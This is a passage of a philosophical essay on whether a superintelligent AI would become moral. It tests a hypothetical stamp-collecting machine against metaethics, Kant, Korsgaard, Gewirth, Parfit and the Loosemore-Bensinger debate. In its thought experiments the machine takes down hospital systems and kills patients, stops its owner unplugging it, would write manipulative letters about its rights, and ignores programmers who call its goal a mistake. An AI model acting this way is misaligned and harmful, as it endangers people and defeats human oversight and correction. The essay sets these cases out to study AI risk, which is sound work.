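A LessWrong reader replied that mathematics has axioms. For centuries, people assumed that two lines parallel to the same line are parallel to each other, but mathematicians later found consistent geometries in which this is false. Human morality may rest on similar starting points, such as the idea that the happiness of thinking beings is good. A mind with other starting points could reason without error and reach a moral system that most people would find appalling. To answer this, a realist has to explain how reasoning can lead a mind to true starting points as well as consistent beliefs.

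Mathematics also helps the stamp collector collect stamps. If the device got its calculus wrong, it would mispredict the world and collect fewer stamps, but wrongly believing that killing is permissible would not in itself reduce the number it collected. So even if moral and mathematical truths were equally easy to discover, a real machine that learned only what helped it collect stamps might have no reason to look for the moral ones.

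Another reader on LessWrong asked how clever an agent would have to be to see the moral truth. If ordinary people are clever enough, it is odd that they disagree so much. If they aren't, it would be lucky if the truth matched what they already value. The blogger replied to a similar challenge that the sun has a certain temperature whether or not everyone knows it. That is a good defence of moral facts, but it doesn't show that they are the ones he expects, and a machine that discovered them might learn that people are wrong about a great deal.

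The blogger also cited GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as evidence, since it can discuss morality as coherently as it discusses other subjects. But a reader pointed out that GPT-4 was trained on human writing, so it could have picked up moral talk from people without discovering any moral truths. A better test would keep moral material out of the training data. *value alignment without moral training preliminary evidence*, a LessWrong post, presents early evidence of this kind, but its writer admits that the evidence is limited and asks researchers with more resources to run a stronger test. Even a clear success would support only the second step, because a machine that reasoned its way to correct moral beliefs might still not act on them.

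### Would knowledge of right and wrong move it?

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires and emotions. Someone can use reason to learn that a thing exists or how to get it, but she won't act on the information unless she wants something. Hume thought that a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work. Without such a mistake, he said, even someone who preferred "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" would not be unreasonable.

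The modern version of this view is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move an agent to act without a desire. The stamp collector fits the theory well because its probabilities play the role of beliefs and its stamp count plays the role of a desire.

A different view, motivational internalism, is that anyone who judges an action right is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Bromwich (2013) traces the view's appeal to common-sense morality. If a man insists that he ought to give money to famine relief but feels no motivation to do so, we may doubt that he means it. Motivational externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They think moral judgements motivate most people because most people already care about doing right.

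If moral judgements are beliefs, and beliefs can't motivate by themselves (the Humean theory), then moral judgements can't necessarily motivate, which contradicts internalism. Philosophers avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the three claims, and their choice greatly affects whether knowing the moral facts would motivate the stamp collector.

| What they give up | Usual name for the view | What it means for the stamp collector |
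|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements are beliefs | Expressivism | It could know every fact and still lack the attitudes that moral judgements express |
| Moral judgements necessarily motivate | Externalism | It could know what is right and not care |
| Beliefs never motivate by themselves | Anti-Humeanism | Knowing what is right might be enough to move it |

Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, describes two ways of rejecting the Humean theory. Some philosophers think certain beliefs can motivate by themselves, while others think moral judgements are a third kind of mental state with features of both beliefs and desires. The argument from knowledge needs both a view of this sort and moral realism.

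Philosophers are almost evenly divided over internalism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 41% accepted or leaned towards it and 39% favoured externalism. PhilPapers' more detailed page, *Moral motivation*, adds that 12% were undecided and 6% thought the question too unclear to answer. PhilPapers also compared similar groups of philosophers from 2009 and 2020, this time including those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue in the percentages. Support for internalism fell from 35% to 30%, and support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

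Dung reports that 41% of specialists in metaethics favour internalism and 45% favour externalism. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably smaller. The argument therefore combines realism, which is popular, with internalism, which realists often reject.

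### The amoralist and the good person

The usual objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who knows what is right and doesn't care. The philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to defend externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He argued that we can conceive of someone who accepts moral demands as more than social conventions but is unmoved by them. When such a person asks "Why should I be moral?", the question seems to make sense. Brink thought internalists dismissed it too quickly, since they have to say that nobody could be an amoralist.

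The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* notes that motivation seems to fail in people who are mentally sound and composed, as well as in those who are deranged or dejected. Bromwich says that externalists often point to psychopaths and people with depression. Depression is the more useful example, because a person with severe depression may have cared about her duties for years. She still believes that she ought to visit her mother, and understands this as well as she did last month, but the belief no longer motivates her to go.

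These cases don't prove that complete indifference is possible. A psychopath may have a poor grasp of morality, and someone with depression may feel a motive too faint to overcome her exhaustion. Most internalists reply that a true amoralist either doesn't understand the word "right" or isn't using it sincerely. Dung shows why this reply is of little help to anyone who hopes the stamp collector will reform. If sincere moral judgement requires motivation, an indifferent machine hasn't made such a judgement, however well it writes about ethics, and it still infects the hospitals. The argument from knowledge then fails at its second step instead of its third.

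The philosopher Michael Smith argued for internalism by considering the opposite kind of person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he described someone who plans to vote for a libertarian party because she thinks it is right. A friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats instead. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for them. Smith said that a theory of moral judgement should explain why such a person's motives reliably follow changes in her moral judgements.

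An internalist can explain this by saying that the new judgement brings the new motive with it. Smith thought an externalist would have to say that the voter has a standing desire to do whatever is right, and that her friend has persuaded her to change her mind about what that is. He objected that good people mainly care about their children's well-being, their friends' happiness and justice for other people, and that they care about these things for their own sake. He called it a fetish to care about them only because they are right.

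Externalists reply that a person can have both kinds of motive. A mother can love her daughter directly and also want to do what is right, and the second desire may matter only when she is unsure or tempted. The desire to do right seems especially natural in Smith's example, because someone who changes her vote after a moral argument may well do so because she wants to get the moral question right. Smith's objection works better against externalists who think this desire is a good person's only moral motive.

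Whoever is right about the voter, Smith's argument starts from a good person, and nobody claims that the stamp collector is one. He also concludes only that an agent who judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. Dung calls such views conditional internalism and notes that other philosophers use different conditions, such as being psychologically normal. The stamp collector isn't psychologically normal, and whether its indifference makes it irrational depends on what rationality requires, which is a separate dispute.

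### Must a moral truth move every mind?

The argument from knowledge depends on a stronger view than either common internalism or Smith's version, namely that what is right must, by definition, motivate any being that understands it. Yudkowsky couldn't find a standard name for this view, so on Arbital he calls it "universalist moral internalism".

Yudkowsky describes the ordinary view as one on which a person who says that something is morally right is claiming, among other things, that it motivates *her*. A stamp collector that doesn't care about human life therefore can't sincerely say "killing is wrong", but that doesn't affect whether anybody else can. The universalist view connects rightness itself with the motives of every possible mind. If even one mind fully understood that killing is wrong and remained indifferent, then by definition killing wouldn't be wrong.

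Yudkowsky lists six options for someone who holds this view and has to deal with a paperclip maximiser. One is to say that the machine isn't intelligent, even though it can build Dyson spheres (vast arrays of solar collectors around a star). Another is to say that it doesn't truly understand what is right, even though it perfectly predicts what people will say about right and wrong. Neither claim changes what the machine does, so the choice of words makes no difference to someone worried about it.

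There may also be a hidden flaw in the reasoning that makes a paperclip maximiser seem possible. Or the machine may lack something that an intact mind needs, which may make it less capable in ways that engineers could measure. Both suggestions could be true, but the definition of "right" is no evidence for either, so we would have to find the flaw or the missing ability.

A universalist could also become a nihilist by reasoning that true moral arguments convince everyone, that no moral argument convinces a paperclip maximiser, and that there are therefore no true moral arguments. Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning undermines itself, because it uses a human standard of justification to reject human standards. Requiring an argument to convince everyone is a human standard, and the maximiser doesn't care whether its own goal meets it.

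The remaining option is to give up the universalist view, and this seems to require people to abandon the least of what they already believe. They can still believe that killing is wrong, and even that anyone who sincerely agrees will have some motive not to kill. They only have to stop expecting a true moral claim to motivate every mind that understands it.

Yudkowsky also uses Hume's distinction to explain why the orthogonality thesis doesn't require moral relativism. A paperclip maximiser computes only the answers to questions of fact, such as how many paperclips would exist if it took a certain action. It never computes what is good or justified, so its behaviour isn't evidence about either. People often mistake this for a rival morality in which paperclips are good, and then ask why such a brilliant machine doesn't notice that human morality has a better justification. The stamp collector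 likewise isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of patients' lives when it brings down hospital systems.

### If beliefs can motivate

Bostrom agrees that the Humean theory supports the orthogonality thesis, since if that theory is true, moral beliefs can't produce moral motives by themselves. But he denies that the thesis depends on the theory, and describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

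An agent could have a standing desire so strong that it overrides the motives its beliefs produce. The stamp collector would then have some motive to spare the hospitals but would bring them down anyway. An agent might also be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. The stamp collector could predict everything that affects the number of stamps and never form a belief about what is right. Finally, it might be possible to build a powerful optimiser with nothing inside it that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. In that case, a discovery about how human beliefs work wouldn't tell us much about the machine.

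Hay's device could be an example of the alien design. Its probabilities resemble beliefs, but they can affect its actions only through the stamp count. If some human beliefs move people directly, human minds must have a connection from belief to action that Hay's design lacks. An anti-Humean could say that without this connection the device doesn't know that killing is wrong. But then perfect prediction isn't enough for moral knowledge, so a critic can't establish the second step just by pointing out how well informed the device is.

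Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that necessarily motivate anybody who fully comprehends them. He replies that an agent might still be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. This reply protects the thesis because Bostrom means only instrumental rationality by "intelligence". A realist who thinks that moral insight comes with general intelligence will want a reason to believe that an agent could have that intelligence without the insight.

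In the LessWrong discussion, one reader imagined engineers who build a machine to discover true norms but forget to make it follow them. The reader concluded that even if moral norms are objectively true, a further premise is needed to show that knowing them would motivate an agent. The blogger agreed and said he had argued for that premise too. He argued that a fully rational agent would see that some goals are irrational and drop them, so his case depends on what reason can demand of an agent.

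### Would the moral motive be strong enough?

Internalism usually implies only *some* motivation, which may be very weak. In the earlier example, the device preferred infecting the world's computers to writing letters unless each death counted as a loss of more than 98,300 stamps. If learning the moral facts made it count each death as a loss of 1,000 stamps, it would have a real moral motive, but that motive would have to be about 98 times as strong to change its decision.

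A fixed motive is also more easily outweighed as the number of stamps at stake grows. If a successful infection would produce a trillion stamps instead of a billion, each death would have to count as much as almost 100 million stamps for the device to choose the letters. To be safe at every scale, the moral motive would need absolute priority over stamps, so that the device compared stamp totals only among plans with the same risk of death. Such a device would be moral in at least one important respect, but absolute priority is a much stronger requirement than the internalist's "at least somewhat".

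Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, considers a more hopeful possibility in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the Better Futures series. A person's selfish wants usually have diminishing returns. If her wish to help others has constant returns, she could spend most of her money on helping them once she is rich enough, even if the wish is weak.

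A weak moral motive could reform a stamp collector that cares less and less about each extra stamp, but it couldn't reform Hay's, which values every stamp equally. Suppose the device can spend each unit of resources on one stamp or on helping people, and each unit of help has a value of 0.01. If every stamp is worth 1, the device always buys stamps. But if the value of its collection is the square root of the number of stamps, then after about 2,500 stamps another one adds less than 0.01, and the device spends the rest of its resources on helping people.

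Forethought doubts that the argument will work well even for people. Some selfish wants may not have diminishing returns, and the essay's example is people who want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items. Each year, billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could plausibly earn. Having more than they need hasn't led most of them to spend mainly on others.

The overriding desire Bostrom describes would block the fourth step. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger replies that strong desires can give way. People have overcome instincts, such as moral disapproval based on disgust, by reflecting on them, and he expects a machine that experienced pleasure to realise that pleasure is more worth producing than paperclips. But the people who overcame disgust usually also cared about fairness or suffering, and could use one of their values to criticise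 another. A machine that wants only stamps has no second value to use this way unless the knowledge itself provides one. His reply therefore depends on the third step and can't separately show that the new motive would win.

### Would well-informed people converge?

Forethought asks the related question of whether most powerful humans with superintelligent advisers would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. The essay reports that a surprising number of its early readers thought so. Some version of this view, if true, would make a global dictatorship less frightening, because the dictator would eventually work out what is best and do it.

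The convergence that Forethought has in mind requires people to want what is good *de dicto*, that is, to want whatever turns out to be good. A woman who wants to help the poor, and would still want to if she learned that something else was better, is motivated only by a particular good thing, so she might not act on a new moral discovery. Smith thought a good person's main motive shouldn't be the general desire for whatever is good. If he is right, many good people won't automatically change their goals when an adviser tells them the moral truth.

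Forethought gives several reasons not to infer much from today's moral agreement. People with different values agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. They may disagree much more once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. People also have practical reasons to share their neighbours' views. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up very far apart, like two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions.

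Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and faulty reasoning that cause many moral disagreements. But people may choose different starting points and ways of reflecting, or may not want to act on the result. In the essay's example, a man planning to buy his partner a birthday present might conclude, after countless years of reflection, that his partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's and that he should spend the money elsewhere. He may suspect this already and still buy the present.

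According to Forethought, moral realism makes agreement more likely but may make people less willing to act on what they agree about, because the true morality could be very different from anything they now want. People could believe in it and still ignore it if externalism is correct. If internalism is correct, they could avoid learning about it, as people sometimes avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. Hay's device can't avoid learning the moral facts, because it has perfect knowledge from the start. But a less informed stamp collector that expected moral knowledge to make it collect fewer stamps would have an instrumental reason to stay ignorant.

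If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought thinks convergence is even less likely. Two people who wanted to produce as much pleasure as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. With no facts to settle those questions, they would probably answer them differently.

The essay asks whether humanity will reach a future almost as good as possible. That is a very high standard because, in the essay's view, small moral differences could lose most of the value. The stamp collector needs to learn much less to stop being dangerous. Two people who disagree about the ideal society can both see that they shouldn't bring down a hospital, so the essay's arguments don't rule out wide agreement on basic moral rules. But the people in the essay already care about one another to some extent, and the stamp collector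 starts with no such concern.

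## Would reason alone require it to be moral?

Immanuel Kant thought that morality applies to every agent that can reason about what to do, whatever it cares about. If he was right, the stamp collector commits itself to principles that forbid killing hospital patients when it chooses one plan over another. It would contradict itself by killing them, even if nobody had shown it a moral fact or taught it to feel sorry for them.

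The philosopher David Chalmers has applied Hume's and Kant's views of reason to superintelligence. On Hume's view, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant's view is that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational system would be fully moral. If Kant is right and greater intelligence also brings greater rationality, machines that design ever more intelligent machines would also be designing ever more moral ones.

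Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, though he isn't certain. He notes that a machine might be very intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, either because intelligence may not require rationality or because Kant's "rationality" may already include morality. If Kant is right, later machines might reject as irrational the values people gave them, which would make the machines harder for engineers to control.

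### Kant's rule

Kant's basic rule, the categorical imperative, is that an agent should act only on a principle that it could will everyone to follow. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he won't. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises and his plan wouldn't work, so he can't will his principle to be universal. The stamp collector would break the rule in the same way if it used its letters to win donations by falsely promising to return the stamps.

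But the device's overall principle is to do whatever results in the most stamps, and it could will that everyone follow that principle, since billions of people printing stamps would serve its goal.

Kant also gave a version called the Formula of Humanity. As quoted in Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*, it requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means." Kant identified "humanity" with our rational nature, so the word could cover a machine. This version clearly forbids infecting the hospitals, since the device does not treat the patients as ends at all. It is harder to show that every agent has to accept it.

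### Korsgaard: valuing your own agency

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, tried to show this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She concedes that the categorical imperative by itself doesn't rule out selfishness, because an egoist also follows a consistent principle. She therefore adds an argument that agents must value humanity. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out its central part in five steps, and the sixth step below is her extension of it to other people:

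1. To act, an agent must treat some impulse as a reason.
2. It can do this only if the impulse fits some way in which it identifies itself, such as being a father.
3. It can keep any such identity only if it also identifies itself as a being that needs reasons, which is what Korsgaard means by "humanity".
4. It can do that only if it values its humanity.
5. So every agent must value its own humanity.
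6. Reasons can't be private, so every agent must also value the humanity of others.

In Stern's example, a man wants to buy a toy because it will make his daughter happy, which is a reason for him because he is her father. But he can ask why he should go on thinking of himself as a father, and if he answers that he is also a husband, he can question that too. Korsgaard thinks he can stop only at his identity as a being that needs reasons, because even questioning that identity would mean looking for reasons. If he thought it was worthless, it couldn't support his other identities.

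Korsgaard's argument fails to apply to Hay's device at step 1, because the device never asks whether an impulse is a good reason to act. It sends whichever packets have the highest expected stamp count. Korsgaard could reply that the device doesn't act at all, in her sense, and that her argument was never about such machines. That reply would leave her argument intact, but it wouldn't stop the device from harming hospitals.

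Suppose someone builds a more reflective collector, which examines each plan and asks whether it has a reason to carry it out. It thinks of itself as a stamp collector and treats the stamps a plan would yield as the reason to choose it. This machine accepts the first two steps, but it doesn't have to accept step 3, the claim that its identity as a stamp collector needs a deeper identity to support it.

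Stern gives a reason to doubt that step even for people. He imagines someone urging a loving son to become a ruthless city trader and stop wasting time on visits to his sick mother. The son knows that he might have turned out differently if he had grown up elsewhere. But he has no need to look for a deeper identity, because the reasons for becoming a trader would appeal only to someone who had already stopped being a loving son. The reflective collector can say the same about stamps, since an appeal to the patients' lives would move it only if it already cared about something other than stamps.

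Stern thinks another version of Korsgaard's argument is better. Suppose I choose to eat a piece of cake. The cake isn't good in itself, so I must think it is good because it benefits me, and a benefit to me can matter only if I matter. Somebody who thought her own life was worthless would have no reason to eat it.

But the stamp collector doesn't collect stamps for its own benefit, and it would destroy itself to add one more to the final count. Stern also worries that Satan could use this reasoning to conclude that his devilish nature is valuable. He therefore reworks the argument so that agents must value leading a life that contains reasons, and so must value themselves as rational agents. He thinks this succeeds if one accepts Korsgaard's view that what is worth doing depends on us. Even then, a stamp collector could value its ability to reason merely as a way to get more stamps, and it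 would replace itself with a mindless printing press if that would produce more.

Step 6 is weaker still. Korsgaard bases it on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. The philosopher John Skorupski replied that an egoist's reasons aren't private in that way. Other people can understand them, and even agree that they are good reasons for him, without sharing his aims. The patients could likewise understand why the device infected their hospital, but this wouldn't give the device a reason to spare them.

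### Gewirth: claiming rights

Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, started from what an agent needs in order to act. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is long, but Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, lists its main steps, which come to roughly this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act at all.
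4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. Other agents have the same right, because I claim mine simply as an agent.

Gewirth derives from this the principle of generic consistency, under which every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own.

The stamp collector can accept the first three steps. It pursues stamps, "good" can mean whatever it pursues, and it can't send packets without electricity and a working connection. Step 4 is true of it only in a limited sense. As Bostrom points out, an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake will often still have an instrumental reason to survive. The stamp collector would protect itself only as long as that increased the expected number of stamps. It would sell its own processors for scrap in the last week if that gained it one more stamp.

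The collector can refuse to take step 5, because needing something isn't the same as having a right to it. A chess player needs her king and protects it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Similarly, the collector can predict that its owner will try to unplug it, and stop him, without judging that he would be wronging it. It might write him a moving letter about its rights if that would help, but it would choose the letter as it chooses any other sequence of packets, for its effect on the number of stamps collected.

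Gewirth would say that an agent that denies having a right to freedom accepts that others may interfere with it, which contradicts its own judgement that it must be free. But "may" here means only that nobody has a duty to refrain. An agent can believe that nobody has any duties and still do everything it can to stay free.

Gewirth's argument works better against someone who claims a right for himself and denies it to everyone else. If he says he has the right simply because he is an agent, he must grant it to other agents to be consistent. The stamp collector avoids this problem by claiming no rights.

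### Kornai's proposal

Kornai, a computer scientist, wants to use Gewirth's argument to guarantee that artificial general intelligence won't threaten human existence. He says that if researchers can turn the argument into a formally verified proof, it will override the orthogonality thesis for machines that can reason well enough to understand it.

Kornai looks to mathematics because he doesn't think physical barriers could be reliable enough. By his estimate, safety would require no more than one error in 10 to the power 64 logical operations, whereas the best measurements in physics are accurate to about 12 digits. A mathematical theorem applies however clever a machine is. For example, no machine will ever draw a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Kornai hopes to make ethical principles just as inescapable.

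The proof would take a lot of work. Gewirth's argument takes up 380 pages, and even a shortened version by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld runs to 60. For comparison, Kornai describes a 255-page proof about finite groups that 15 people, many of them part-time, spent six years putting into a form a computer could check. That proof was already written in precise mathematical language, while Gewirth's argument depends on words such as "purpose", "freedom" and "right".

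The comparison with squaring the circle also has an important flaw. No machine can square the circle, whether or not it accepts the theorem, but a machine that rejects Gewirth's proof can still bring down a hospital. At most, the proof would show that the machine had contradicted itself. Kornai admits that this penalty is fairly mild, since people live with contradictions all the time. He also cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that philosophers can offer only rational reasons to be rational.

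A machine that accepted the principle would still have to recognise humans as agents. Kornai points out that few people mind poisoning termites, and a superintelligence might see humans similarly. He also considers a machine with its own moral standpoint that decides to wipe out humanity except for one "Noah" family and start again.

*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, extends this worry to any view on which rational minds converge on the same values. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a cosmic purpose, or a God, to whom humans are irrelevant. Machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set humanity aside. A reader objected that Kant's imperative is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. That is a fair defence of Kant, whose Formula of Humanity would protect any being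 with a rational nature. But the post's warning still applies to people who expect reason to determine a machine's goals and assume that they will like the result.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument is an example of constitutivism, the view that the rules of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent, much as the rules of chess follow from what it is to play chess. David Enoch objected in 2006 that the rules of chess matter only to people who have a reason to play. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes Enoch's example of a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim agency requires. When a constitutivist tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and asks why it should be an agent. Enoch argues that any answer must come from something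 other than the nature of agency.

Ferrero replies that nobody can step outside agency the way they can leave a game of chess. Deciding whether to play chess uses agency. So does asking for a reason to be an agent, because anyone who asks is already weighing reasons. People can decide to give up agency for a while, such as by going to sleep, but they have to use it to make that decision.

Korsgaard also thinks that we can understand value only from the point of view of someone making a choice. She tells people who doubt that reasons are real to "go and make a choice, and you will change your mind." According to Stern, she admits that she can't stop a determined sceptic from abandoning agency altogether, but thinks the rest of us can hardly avoid seeing ourselves as agents.

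Other defenders answer Enoch differently. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's basic norm comes from, and have therefore overestimated the objection's importance.

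These replies may well defeat a shmagent that argues back, but the stamp collector doesn't ask for a reason to be an agent. Ferrero accepts that there can be beings that are completely indifferent to agency, and denies only that they can challenge its standards in a rational argument. Hay's device can send the packets without challenging those standards.

Much also depends on the definition of an agent. Miles's definition, which even a thermostat meets, includes the stamp collector, but it is hard to see how a rule against killing could follow from it. Ferrero defines full agency more narrowly, as the ability to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for and give them. Even that may not imply morality, a question Ferrero leaves aside. A still richer definition that did imply it could exclude the stamp collector. To show that every powerful planner must be moral, a constitutivist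 needs a definition that implies moral rules and also covers every machine that can plan better than we do.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some concerns are irrational in themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except those on future Tuesdays. The man minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes, but when he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

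The man isn't wrong about any ordinary fact. He knows how much the pain will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it, so Hume would have had no grounds for calling his preference unreasonable. Parfit thought it was irrational anyway, since the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the pain is. If Parfit was right, an agent with perfect information can still have an irrational aim, and pursuing stamps even when 10,000 people die as a result might be another example.

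Sharon Street defended such people in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks a person's reasons for action ultimately depend on that person's own values. A perfectly coherent eccentric may therefore be very strange, or frightening, without making any mistake. She also thinks we need to imagine these people in much more detail before judging them.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising her paper, describes one version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets having arranged an agonising operation for that day. On Monday he has to plot against the person he will be on Tuesday, and perhaps he seems irrational because of this conflict. We could remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, but then it is less clear that he is choosing something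 bad for himself.

The stamp collector has no such conflict, because its goal stays the same all year. But it would let the whole collection burn a minute after the final count if that raised the count by one stamp. Somebody who agrees with Parfit could call that cutoff as arbitrary as ignoring Tuesdays.

But removing the arbitrary deadline wouldn't make the device moral. A machine that gave equal weight to stamps collected at any future time would be less arbitrary and probably more dangerous, since it would never have a reason to stop. To criticise that machine, Parfit's supporter has to say that stamps aren't worth pursuing for their own sake and that people's lives are. This is a claim about what is objectively worth caring about, so it brings back the dispute over moral realism.

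Bostrom leaves open whether the man in Parfit's example is irrational, and says only that the man isn't necessarily *unintelligent*. The man could be an excellent planner who finds the cheapest surgeon, books the operation for a Tuesday and makes sure that he can't cancel it when the day comes.

Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis concedes a good deal to Kant and Parfit. It is compatible with the claims that every fully rational agent would be moral and that the stamp collector is deeply irrational. He argues that a system can fail such standards of rationality and still be very powerful. Calling the device irrational doesn't change its predictions or its utility function, so it would still send the infection.

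## Can it understand value without caring about it?

People who find the stamp collector implausible often say it can't really understand what it is doing. This could mean it doesn't understand what its owner meant by "collect stamps", what people call right and wrong, or what makes the hospital patients' suffering bad. These are different kinds of understanding, and someone can have one without the others. A swindler may know exactly what his victims want, and an anthropologist can learn which acts a society forbids without agreeing with any of its rules.

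### What its owner meant

The device's owner will protest that he never meant it to take down hospitals. Hay's answer was that the device doesn't take his intentions into account. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that no machine clever enough to be dangerous could be so obtuse. He criticises stories in which machines try to make people happy and do something appalling. In one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

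The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling human faces. Yudkowsky warned that the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, because the network would classify them as real smiles. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

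Loosemore thinks such stories rely on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows it never doubts its own reasoning, even when it arrives at an absurd plan and everyone objects. But any superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short, so it would have good reason to believe its programmers when they say the plan is a mistake. In an online exchange, Loosemore also asked why anyone would expect a machine to fail this easy test and then pass all the harder ones, such as outwitting the people who come to unplug it.

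Loosemore anticipated the complaint that he was just redefining "superintelligence" to exclude machines that make this mistake. He answered that the complaint fails if there are substantive reasons to distinguish two kinds of machine.

The best-known reply, from Rob Bensinger, is that the genie knows but doesn't care. People whose wishes go wrong tend to assume that the genie was stupid, weak or malicious. Bensinger adds that it may have understood the wish perfectly and not cared what the wisher meant. Intelligence gives the genie an accurate picture of the world, including the wisher's values, but doesn't put those values into its utility function. A LessWrong comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, applies this to Loosemore's example. The machine would understand that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but would keep pursuing it as well as it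 could "in its acknowledged fallibility".

This answers Hibbard's objection. The AI can use its world model to tell a smiley from a human face, but it chooses what to do by score, and the scoring network gives both the same score.

It also answers Loosemore's objection in the case of the stamp collector. Hay's device can treat any of its predictions as uncertain. The owner's protest is excellent evidence about what he wants, and the device would revise its model to reflect that. But the protest is no evidence that the plan will produce fewer stamps. Calling the plan incoherent assumes that the device is trying to please its owner.

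Loosemore's objection is much stronger against a machine that has to work out what its goal is. Suppose a machine has the goal of making people happy, and works out what happiness is with the same faculties it uses for everything else. If billions of people scream at the sight of the jars, that is evidence that the plan will fail by the machine's own standard. A machine that ignored this evidence would be reasoning badly, and it might well reason badly about other things too. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether "happy" in the utility function stands for a fixed formula, such as the level of dopamine in the brain, or for a concept that improves as the machine learns.

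### Which came first?

Bensinger expects something like a fixed formula because programmers write the machine's goal before they or the machine fully understand human values. They write it into a "seed", a modest early program that will improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence. By the time the machine understands those values, it is already using everything it learns to pursue the goal they gave it, and its understanding comes too late to help them write the seed.

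Hay's device has this order built in, since its owner decides how it will score outcomes before switching it on. Loosemore denies that every intelligent machine has to work this way. He calls the usual design "Canonical Logical AI". It reasons with explicit symbols and has a separate component for its goals. In his alternative, "swarm relaxation", many simple elements adjust to one another, much as in a neural network, until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Motives arise in the same way as thoughts, so the machine has no separate goal statement that the rest of its knowledge can't affect. He points out that nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas people, about seven billion of them, were already swarm relaxation intelligences.

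Loosemore is right that a mind doesn't need to keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking. But the world's seven billion people include torturers and con artists, who understand well what other people want from them. Under his alternative, understanding could change a machine's motives, but isn't guaranteed to. Loosemore became a little more cautious too. In the 2014 paper, he predicts that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and make itself safe. In the LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

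Engineers can also deliberately reverse the order. Language model developers first train a system to understand language and then use that understanding to shape its behaviour, so Bensinger's warning doesn't apply to them in its original form.

### A machine built to do what was meant

Suppose the owner rewrites the utility function so that it scores each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it fits what he meant by "collect stamps". The device is sure that the infection would score 0 and that a modest haul from auctions would score 60. Writing to collectors would score 90 if he doesn't mind the device begging in his name and 10 if he does, and the device thinks these are equally likely.

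The letters have an expected score of 50 and the auctions score 60, so without more information the device would buy at auction. But it can email him first. If he says yes, it sends the letters and scores 90, and if he says no, it buys at auction and still scores 60. Asking has an expected score of 75, so the device emails him before choosing.

Loosemore's objection succeeds against this machine. Misreading its owner would be a failure by its own standard, and a better world model would make it more obedient.

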